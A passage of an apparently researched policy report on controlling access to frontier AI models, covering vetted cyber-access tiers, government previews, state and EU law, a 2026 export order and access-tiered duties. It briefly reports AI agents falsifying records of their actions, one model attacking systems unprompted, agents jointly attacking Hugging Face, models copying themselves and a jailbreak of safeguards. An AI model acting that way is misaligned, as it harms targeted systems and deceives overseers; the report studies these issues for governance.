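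Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards. Those for biology and other fields stay on. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data. A customer who wants to use the model on clients' systems needs separate approval. So far Anthropic allows this only if the clients can't direct the model or see its raw output.

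Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and human reviewers check what its automated systems flag. But organisations that already had permission to use its Fable or Mythos models without data retention can join on the same basis, which presumably leaves Anthropic with much less data to examine if something goes wrong.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In Anthropic's developer console, a Red Team or Specialized customer with too many users loses access in every workspace until the customer removes some of them.

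The checks have weak points. For many of the security requirements, such as background checks and control over outgoing traffic, organisations only have to attest that they comply. On Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work. A photo ID confirms a person's identity but not their intentions. The lower tier's limits therefore matter a great deal. Even carefully selected partners can expose a model through their outside connections, as happened when the group got into Mythos Preview through a vendor.

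OpenAI's equivalent started in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they defend computer systems. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*, OpenAI also trained a separate model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused less security work than the standard model and could analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI might place extra restrictions on some of the model's features for customers whose use it can't see.

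Anthropic relaxes the safeguards around its existing models. OpenAI does this too, but it also changed the weights of GPT-5.4-Cyber so that the model refuses less, and anyone who stole those weights would get a model with reduced refusals.

According to its *Trusted Access for Cyber* page, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could help strengthen cybersecurity. Approval isn't automatic, and customers are responsible for staying within the scope OpenAI approves. Companies must also agree to answer further questions after they get access. OpenAI says on its application form for companies that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

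In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one applicant described being refused access after passing the identity check. OpenAI said that it couldn't verify the person or that the account was ineligible, and support staff reportedly couldn't find out why or escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. This is one person's account, and a software bug may have caused the refusal, but applicants can't correct a mistake if they don't know why they were refused.

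### What do governments get?

Governments have tested models before release for several years, mostly by agreement. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. CAISI, which the US government refocused on national security in 2025, has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Some of the strongest public evidence about models without safeguards comes from these two bodies. For example, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for, a result that a developer under pressure to launch might not have published.

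In June 2026 the White House went further with an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the order provides for the US government to preview "covered models" before any other trusted partner. Companies take part voluntarily. A classified threshold determines which models are covered, and nobody has publicly explained what the government's access involves.

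The government also uses these models, so outsiders can't tell whether an agency is using the preview to look for dangerous flaws, to prepare its own defences, or to find vulnerabilities it can exploit in other countries' systems. The preview may also be less voluntary than it sounds. RUSI points out that early access can help a company win government contracts, and ten days after the order the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

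Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over what a government may do with a model once it has access, specifically whether it may use frontier models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The US government designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. In June, after a G7 meeting with company leaders, President Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. According to RUSI's commentary, this improvement in relations may be temporary or cosmetic.

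There is a serious case for letting the government decide, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and an army can't easily depend on a supplier that might refuse a lawful use in the middle of a war. But a contract is one of the few outside checks on a government that can classify its own conduct, and the developer may know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable to control a weapon. The supply-chain designation did not settle the question and mainly made it more damaging for a company to refuse.

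A developer also has to be able to see a use to stop it. On a classified network it would probably see very little, so its limits would depend on the department's own lawyers and officials. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem with other customers, since it says it is more cautious about applicants whose main clients are military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies, because they may pass capabilities on or use them for something else.

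### Too little access, or too much private power?

In 2026 some AI safety researchers began to call for "model access parity", meaning that outside researchers and auditors should be able to use roughly the same models as a developer's staff. They worry about models that developers never release, and about delays, safeguards, high prices and the lack of fine-tuning. If only insiders have the best tools, outsiders may be unable to check a developer's claims or keep up with its research.

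A delay matters more the faster models improve. If their usefulness for research doubled once a year, a three-month delay would leave outsiders with models about 16% less useful than the staff's. If it doubled every month, the outsiders' models would be only one-eighth as useful. Nobody has shown that progress will become that fast, so the strongest version of this complaint is about the future, but part of it already applies. Some safety researchers say that Fable 5's classifiers against building rival models have blocked legitimate work, and the Cyber Verification Program can't help them with that.

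Developers can rightly answer that every extra user is another possible leak, but the added risk may be small. Suppose 2,000 employees have access and a company admits 400 outsiders. If outsiders are as likely as employees to be malicious or compromised, the expected number of such people rises by 20%. If outsiders are five times as likely, it doubles. The case for parity therefore depends heavily on the outsiders' own security, which small research groups may struggle to afford.

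RUSI's commentary objects to companies setting their own access tiers. It raises the questions of what published criteria they use and what an applicant can do about a refusal. Some security researchers don't know what kind of access they have received. Countries outside the United States have little say, and their users can lose a model overnight. Without a common standard, each company also has to negotiate alone with the US government, which can then pressure it more easily.

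Anthropic's October terms list qualifications, security requirements and reasons it might turn an applicant down. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. But the listed factors leave Anthropic a lot of discretion, and for Specialized Access the US government makes part of the decision. Publishing the rules is an improvement on Glasswing, whose first members Anthropic simply picked, but rejected applicants still have no one independent to appeal to.

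Both groups of critics would probably welcome clear criteria and reasons for refusals, but they conflict when a developer has to decide whether to admit someone new. Supporters of parity want developers to grant access more often and earlier, including to models that no customer can buy. But if the developer chooses which safety groups get this access, it gains more of the private power that RUSI's commentary criticises, and a group that depends on the developer's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it.

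Neutral rules would reduce favouritism, but they would also oblige the company to admit anyone who met them, and an impostor could use very detailed rules to work out what to forge. The government could decide who gets access instead. The June order suggests that the government might keep its criteria secret, and the export directive shows that it might exclude foreign evaluators altogether.

The conflict is mildest for people who want to study a model. A developer can let them examine its internals on its own servers, under the controls Hurel and colleagues describe, and restrict what they take away. People who want to use the model for their own research are harder to accommodate. A developer could give them its best model with the cyber and biology classifiers on, but these also block some legitimate work. If an unreleased model's research and hacking abilities both come from its skill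 at programming, giving outsiders equal access would give more people a dangerous capability.

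## What do existing laws require?

Companies imposed most of the access rules described so far on themselves. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now add some duties. In June 2026, the US government also used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models almost overnight.

Older laws apply to thieves. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's files under trade-secret law, which would presumably cover stolen weights too. But prosecutors act after a theft, when nobody can get the copy back. The newer laws apply to developers and are meant to make thefts and accidents less likely.

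### Who has to comply?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

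New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, has almost word for word the same definitions as California's law. It covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state, but exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

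Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that a company that only uses, hosts or licenses someone else's model is not a frontier developer under RAISE. California's definition works the same way. Neither law therefore imposes frontier developer duties on a cloud company that stores the weights, a vetted customer with Mythos 5 or an outside evaluator, even though the group that got into Mythos Preview did so through a vendor.

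The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which comes from capabilities at or near the frontier. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would therefore fall under the EU rules but neither state's law. Even so, the EU's safety guidance was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would qualify, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

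These EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could start enforcing them a year later, for example by demanding access to a model or having it recalled (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027 (AICEP, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

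The Act states its duties in a few lines. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands them into ten detailed commitments on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax aren't on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

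| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; binding | Pending until 1 January 2027; then binding | In force; binding | In use since 2025; voluntary |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Signatories with such models |
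| Unreleased weights | Publish security practices and follow them | The same | "Adequate" cybersecurity | A list of specific measures, or equivalents |
| Insiders | Security practices must cover them; protection for some whistleblowers | Security practices must cover them | Not mentioned separately | Background checks, training and integrity tests |
| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | Coverage disputed | Light tests during development; full assessment before release |
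| Theft of weights | Report within 15 days if it causes death or injury | Report within 72 hours on the same condition | Report "without undue delay" if it counts as a serious incident | Report within five days, with no injury needed |
| Access for evaluators | None required | None required | The Commission can demand it | Deep access where appropriate |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |

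The EU allows much larger fines than California. California can fine a company with $500 million in revenue at most $1 million, or 0.2% of its revenue, while the EU can fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million, or 3%. In both California and New York, only large developers face the main fines, and only the attorney general can sue for them. New York had planned much higher fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment reduced them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

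### How must companies protect unreleased weights?

In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard, so a developer can comply by describing weak practices and following them. It can redact details that would help an attacker. It can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

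Even so, the law makes it riskier to break a published promise. A large developer can be fined if it doesn't follow its own framework or makes a materially false claim about following it. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a company promises to restrict access to weights only where that is "commercially practicable", as Meta does for its most dangerous models, a prosecutor would find it hard to prove a breach. New York requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", which may make frameworks a little less vague.

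The EU Act requires adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The Code says what this should involve. For unreleased weights, signatories agree to:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- raise an alert if someone copies the weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit
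- check at least every six months which people and programs may use them
- limit how many people can reach them without going through a restricted interface
- run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change them

A signatory can replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same aim, if it explains why. Confidential computing is required only "as appropriate".

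Each signatory also has to name the attackers it is defending against. At a minimum, these include insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. That outside group is close to what RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The Code also requires companies to consider "other expected threat actors", though it doesn't name hostile states. Anthropic has said that a determined state might well get hold of Mythos 5's biological capabilities, so the company would find it hard to argue that it didn't expect such an attacker.

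The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines insider threats broadly enough to include senior managers and AI models that try to copy themselves. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is narrower and doesn't cover any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it can't rely on ASL-3 alone to show that it meets the Code's security commitment.

The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. This matches RAND's view that there is no value in guarding what is already public. But it includes no method for comparing two models when one is better overall and the other is better at, say, virology.

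California also protects whistleblowers, which RAISE does not. A developer may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with directors and senior executives, except any whom a report accuses. That exception could matter if a company's leaders are abusing their access. The whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer without such a role who noticed a hidden loyalty in a model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

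### Do the laws reach models that never leave the company?

California's law covers internal use of AI models to a limited extent. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and how it deals with models that get around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York has a similar requirement, but the regulator must agree to any different schedule. Both states keep these summaries confidential, so the public may never learn that a dangerous internal model exists.

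A developer must publish a report on a model's risks only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners would therefore count as deployment, but the six weeks of internal use before it would not.

The EU Act's requirements are less clear. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to internal use. A company that uses a system in its own business may be "putting it into service", and people in the EU may use the output. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a developer could describe much of its internal use in those terms. According to the Act's preamble, the rules shouldn't apply to some models used purely for internal processes, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant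 obligations. This favours the stricter reading for frontier models, although a preamble only guides how courts interpret the binding text.

Signatories to the Code promise somewhat more. They agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's development and to continue developing or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also have to count versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, so a helpful-only version isn't exempt from assessment just because customers will never use it.

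But a signatory has to complete a full risk assessment only before it puts the model on the market, and it normally sends the report to the EU's AI Office by then. The report must describe how the company has already used the model, including to build or test other models. If a company used a model for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the Office might not learn most of this until the release. If the company never released the model, it might never have to send a report.

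### What must a company report after something goes wrong?

California and New York treat unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so neither state would require a report of the theft itself if someone stole an unreleased model and nobody was hurt. The version of RAISE that New York first passed required reports of unauthorised access to weights and unauthorised use of a model, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended version uses California's narrower wording.

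This is a serious weakness because the authorities have the best chance of tracing a thief or warning other developers soon after the theft, before anyone has used the model for harm. A report made only after somebody is injured may be useless.

The Code handles theft much better. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning, or having reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model was involved. It must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The duty is less certain for companies that haven't signed the Code, because the Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death or damage to property and doesn't mention stolen weights.

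The incidents of 2026 show how differently the rules work, although nobody appears to have taken weights in them. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The Code gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a cyberattack by one of their models, so the report would have been due by 25 July. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so OpenAI could not easily have argued that the rules didn't yet apply.

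In California, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on a different category, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions during a test of hacking, not deception. OpenAI could argue that this didn't make a catastrophe more likely, while the state could answer that about 700 agents had just attacked another company together. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had 15 days to report it, whereas under RAISE it would have had 72 hours.

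The Discord group's use of Mythos Preview probably falls outside both state laws because its members never accessed the model's weights and nobody was hurt. The Code's definition of a stolen model also concerns weights and related files leaving their secure storage, so Anthropic might have to report such a case only if it considered the vendor's lapse a serious breach in itself.

### Must developers let evaluators in?

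Neither state gives outside evaluators a right to test anything. A large developer has to explain how it uses third parties and, when it releases a model, how much they were involved. It can comply by truthfully reporting that they weren't involved. California does remove one obstacle to early access for evaluators, since granting it doesn't count as deployment and doesn't trigger the public report.

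In the EU, the Commission can demand access to a model for itself or for independent experts it appoints. The Code goes further by making outside evaluation a normal part of a release. A signatory can skip it if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

Evaluators should get access to logits, activations, gradients, the raw chain of thought and a helpful-only version of the model, where appropriate to the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far longer than the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against those who test in good faith, and normally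 can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days.

The Code also bars developers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs before release without express permission. This protects the tests but makes misuse of an evaluator's login harder to detect. A developer can still run background checks, limit what its interface returns and make permission to keep logs part of the agreement. If developers always required that permission, however, the rule would do little to protect the tests.

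### What triggers each duty?

| Duty | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (both states) | Training compute and revenue |
| Publish a report on a new model (both states) | Training compute and release; revenue for the risk assessments |
| Send summaries of internal risk assessments (both states) | Training compute, revenue and internal use |
| Report an incident (both states) | Training compute and, for stolen weights, death or injury |
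| Manage risks and protect the model (EU Act) | Capability, presumed from training compute |
| Protect unreleased weights (Code) | Capability compared with open models |
| Complete a full risk assessment and report (Code) | Release |
| Run background checks (Code) | Access to unreleased weights |

Training compute is a convenient trigger because a company can estimate it before training begins, but it doesn't reflect who can use a model or which safeguards are on. For example, it can't be used to distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because they have the same weights. A smaller model distilled from a frontier one might also fall below the threshold, since the state laws count the compute used to train the smaller model, not the frontier one.

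Of the duties in the table, only the Code's background checks depend directly on a person's access to the weights. The Code also allows, but doesn't require, companies to run their lighter tests when they give more users or tools access to a model. California must recommend any updates to its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, so it could soon reconsider how well training compute works as part of those definitions.

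### The export order of June 2026

The US government also regulated access, but under a very different rule that divided people by nationality. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

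Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. An ordinary account doesn't show its owner's citizenship, and many requests come through other companies' software. If an American firm had built Fable 5 into its sales tool, a Canadian employee could have used the model without knowing it, and Anthropic would have seen only the firm's account.

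Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter didn't exempt Fable 5, so for a few days selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public couldn't use the one with more. This makes some sense if the government trusted those partners more than Fable 5's classifiers. Commerce lifted the order about 18 days after it began.

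On the day of the second letter, another developer released new models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The developer called this a short-term step. The government had not ordered it, but what had happened to Anthropic gave the company an obvious reason to agree.

### How the order worked

The US Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for particular exports, whereas exporters normally check a public list to find this out. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and binds only the company that receives it. The department used such a letter in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China.

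Under the rule on deemed exports, an export order could apply inside Anthropic's own offices. If a company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office, US law treats this as an export to Canada. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under these rules.

Commerce relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

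Mayer Brown lists several ways the letter went beyond earlier practice. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that letting someone use software over the internet wasn't an export if the user didn't receive the technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought Commerce lacked this power. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

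An earlier rule fitted export law better because it dealt with the weights themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted models whose weights were already public. The rule would have applied to sending a copy of the weights abroad, but not to letting a customer abroad use the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and wouldn't enforce it.

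Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, has asked a federal court to cancel the June order and block its enforcement, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its legal authority. The 2018 Act exempts many export decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, which may be why the suit focuses on whether Commerce had the power to issue the order.

The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, was pending at the end of June. Because the order has been lifted, the court may not rule on whether it was legal. Courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, though they can continue if the government could easily issue another. Unless a court rules against this use of the law, Commerce can try it again.

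### Was the order justified?

The government acted after a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The officials feared that foreign users could then use the model to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. On this view, export law has always covered intangible technology, and it is safer to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards.

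Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to look for flaws in a codebase, which other models on the market could also do. It argued that if one such finding were enough to recall a product, no company could release a frontier model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It said it had received no detailed written support for the government's concerns.

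The test results described earlier give each side some support. Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws but far better at writing exploits, so Anthropic's comparison with other models fails if the jailbreak unlocked exploit writing. AISI struggled to get a complete attack out of Fable 5, which makes the government's worst case less likely.

The argument for stopping access first is also weaker for an API than for weights, because Anthropic could have blocked the jailbreak and closed the accounts of people who used it. But nobody can take back an attack program that a user has already obtained, so it could still have been sensible to pause access for a few days, for all users regardless of nationality, while Anthropic fixed the problem.

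Nationality is a poor measure of what a person can do with a model. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal can. A Canadian engineer whom Anthropic had vetted and monitored for years might be a much smaller risk than an anonymous American customer. Ahmad Abouammo, who spied for Saudi Arabia at Twitter, was a US citizen. The first letter would also have barred the staff of Britain's AISI, who look for the kind of weakness that worried the government.

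Nationality is somewhat relevant because a foreign government may find it easier to pressure its own citizens, especially if their families still live there. That is a reason for closer checks on people with ties to particular countries who have access to weights or other secrets, but not for treating every foreign customer alike.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 2,000 privileged users, of whom 600 are foreign nationals and the rest are Americans. Suppose also that 3 in 10,000 of the foreign nationals are malicious or compromised, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the Americans. Barring all the foreign nationals would reduce the expected number of malicious or compromised users from 0.32 to 0.14, so the developer would lose 30% of its privileged users and still have 44% of the risk. If it instead let only 50 of the 2,000 copy the weights, with the same mix of nationalities,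 the expected number of malicious or compromised users who could steal the weights would fall by 97.5%, and all 2,000 could still use the model.

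## How could legal duties rise with the level of access?

Most current legal duties depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, or on whether it has released the model. Researchers have suggested tying more duties to access, so that someone who can copy a model's weights would face stricter rules than someone who can only send prompts to an early version. Most of their proposals are still advice to companies rather than draft laws.

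### What the proposals would change

In December 2024, Kembery and colleagues proposed starting with tests of each kind of access. Governments would wait at least 18 months before considering whether to require companies by law to follow good practice on access. Those 18 months ended in mid-2026, but much of the evidence the researchers wanted is still missing.

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that each developer publish a Responsible Access Policy. Its main tool would be a matrix of access types and user groups. The company would rate each combination as safe and beneficial, uncertain, or undesirable, and say in advance when it would grant or withdraw access. The example matrix covers governments, trusted auditors and partners, researchers, and the public, but not the company's own staff.

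Stix and colleagues focus on AI companies' own staff. They want each company to write an internal usage policy that gives full access to selected people, perhaps with security clearances, and limited or no access to everyone else. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable. An internal team would test each model before staff used it, and a separate board would decide who could use it, if anyone, and for what. The board could review usage every day and audit permissions. Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts for this board, or government officials if a model affects national security.

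They propose these duties for companies, to begin only when a model's test results cross a set threshold. They also acknowledge that an outside board may achieve little if someone else can overrule or disband it. Only a law could stop a chief executive from overruling or disbanding the board.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), builds on reports that California, New York and the EU's Code already require in some form. Companies would tell regulators how many people have each level of access, who qualifies for each level, and how many people can use versions with weaker safeguards. The count would include people with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Companies would also describe how they search their logs for unusual behaviour, and report the results of tests that simulate attacks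 by insiders working with a foreign state.

Regulators would learn a lot from this, but the guide sets no limit on how many people may have access. A company could comply by reporting that 2,000 people can copy its best model. IAPS itself says reports can't replace technical safeguards.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, go furthest in giving power to regulators. They propose three tiers:

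- AI for Learning: deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously, with open weights
- AI for Exploration: stronger models for research and development, with registration, identity checks and usage records that tighten as capability rises
- Full-Scale Frontier AI: the most capable models, which only vetted organisations may use, with full logs and no public weights

An independent body would score each model from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest score decides the tier:

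T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_field, T_purpose and safety)

A model that scores 1, 1, 3 and 2 therefore goes in the frontier tier. This rule is simple and cautious, but it sorts models rather than the people who have access to them. A bank employee who sends prompts to a frontier model and an engineer who can copy its weights would both be working with a model in that tier, and the scheme has no separate duties for the engineer.

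### Would background checks help?

The EU's Code already calls for background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for workers with security clearances, predicts that the United States could go further. It says the Intelligence Authorization Act, a measure on US intelligence agencies, could lead to continuous vetting of staff, monitoring of their behaviour, and protection of weights like that of weapons designs. This is one site's forecast, and much of it concerns AI for national security, not commercial models.

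A background check looks for warning signs in someone's past, such as a criminal record, large debts or a false employment history, but it can't predict what the person will do later. Linwei Ding began stealing from Google years after it hired him, so even a perfect check before his first day might have found nothing. IAPS accepts that even the best personnel security can't eliminate the risk and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

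Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company checks 2,000 people, and the check catches half of those who are malicious or compromised but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If 1 in 200 is malicious or compromised, the check catches five of the ten and flags about 40 honest people. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the group will usually include no one dangerous, but the check will still flag about 40 honest people. On average, it would flag about 400 honest people for each dangerous one it caught. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look rather than an automatic refusal.

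### What pathogen and nuclear rules show

In the United States, nobody may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus, without a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services. Stix and colleagues point out that this requirement applies whatever the purpose, long before anyone sells a product. Applicants must submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment. An AI law could similarly start to apply when someone gets access to a dangerous model, rather than when a company releases it.

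Under US chemical rules, a manufacturer that wants to test a new substance on a small market without the usual notice must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum amount it will make and the maximum number of people it will supply or expose. An AI developer could likewise declare how many people may use a helpful-only version and for how long, then ask permission to exceed that number.

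Pathogens, like weights, can be stolen while the laboratory's inventory still looks complete, because a thief can grow more of a bacterium from a tiny sample. But a government can list dangerous pathogens by name, while a developer may create new checkpoints every day. A regulator couldn't approve every checkpoint, so it would have to license the organisation and its procedures.

Stix and colleagues' review covers what these rules require, but not their cost or how many thefts they have prevented. The 2001 anthrax attacks show why authorised staff need some oversight. Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at a US Army laboratory. He died before a trial could test that conclusion. Congress tightened the rules in 2002, so the case is weak evidence of how well the present rules work.

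Nuclear security relies less on trusting individuals. Stix and colleagues suggest that AI companies borrow dual control from nuclear weapons, so that nobody can take a critical action alone. They also suggest resident inspectors, as in the nuclear industry. Inspectors might be affordable because there are few frontier developers. Placing two at each of 15 companies would take only 30 people, although they would need skills that AI companies pay highly for.

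### An illustrative grid

The grid below is an illustration, not a proposal from any government or researcher. It combines Kembery and Reed's idea of a matrix with MAIAM's principle that access should come with more conditions as capability rises. It covers only access beyond an ordinary user's. The rows describe what a model can do with its safeguards off. An untested model goes in the bottom row until tests justify moving it.

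| Model capability | Use with safeguards on | Use with safeguards off | Changing the model | Copying weights or controlling servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than a free download | None | None | Basic | Basic |
| Better than a free download, with no known catastrophic skills | Basic | Basic | Vetted | Dual control |
| Could significantly help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks | Basic | Vetted | Dual control | Audited |

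Each level includes the duties of the levels above it in this table.

| Level | Duties it adds |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the company's ordinary security |
| Basic | A named account for each person; logs; an end date for access |
| Vetted | A background check; reports of serious incidents to a regulator within five days |
| Dual control | Approval by two people for listed actions; a separate team that reads the logs |
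| Audited | Repeated background checks; a yearly outside audit |

The clearest of the three cases is **an evaluator who has two weeks of access to a version with its classifiers turned off**. If the model could significantly help with a major cyberattack, the evaluator needs a background check and an account in their own name that closes on day 14. The developer keeps logs, and if a stranger uses the model through a stolen login, that must be reported to the regulator. Two people don't need to approve each prompt, because the evaluator can't change or copy the model.

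A six-week background check would be too slow for a two-week test, so evaluators would need approval in advance. The grid is also rather coarse, because it would treat a helpful-only version the same way even though that version has lost its trained refusals as well.

An employee who is allowed to fine-tune an unreleased checkpoint needs dual control, because nobody has tested the checkpoint and it therefore starts in the bottom row. If the employee starts 20 training runs a day and a colleague has to approve each one, the colleague will soon stop reading the requests. It would be better for two people to approve the general permission once, then approve only particular actions, such as removing refusals, training on hazardous biology, or passing the result to a model that customers use.

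Fine-tuning can also move a model to a different row. A checkpoint might pass its tests and move up to the middle row, and the employee might then train it to write software exploits. The grid gives the employee a clear starting point, but the company has to assess the new version and apply the grid again whenever a run could add a dangerous skill.

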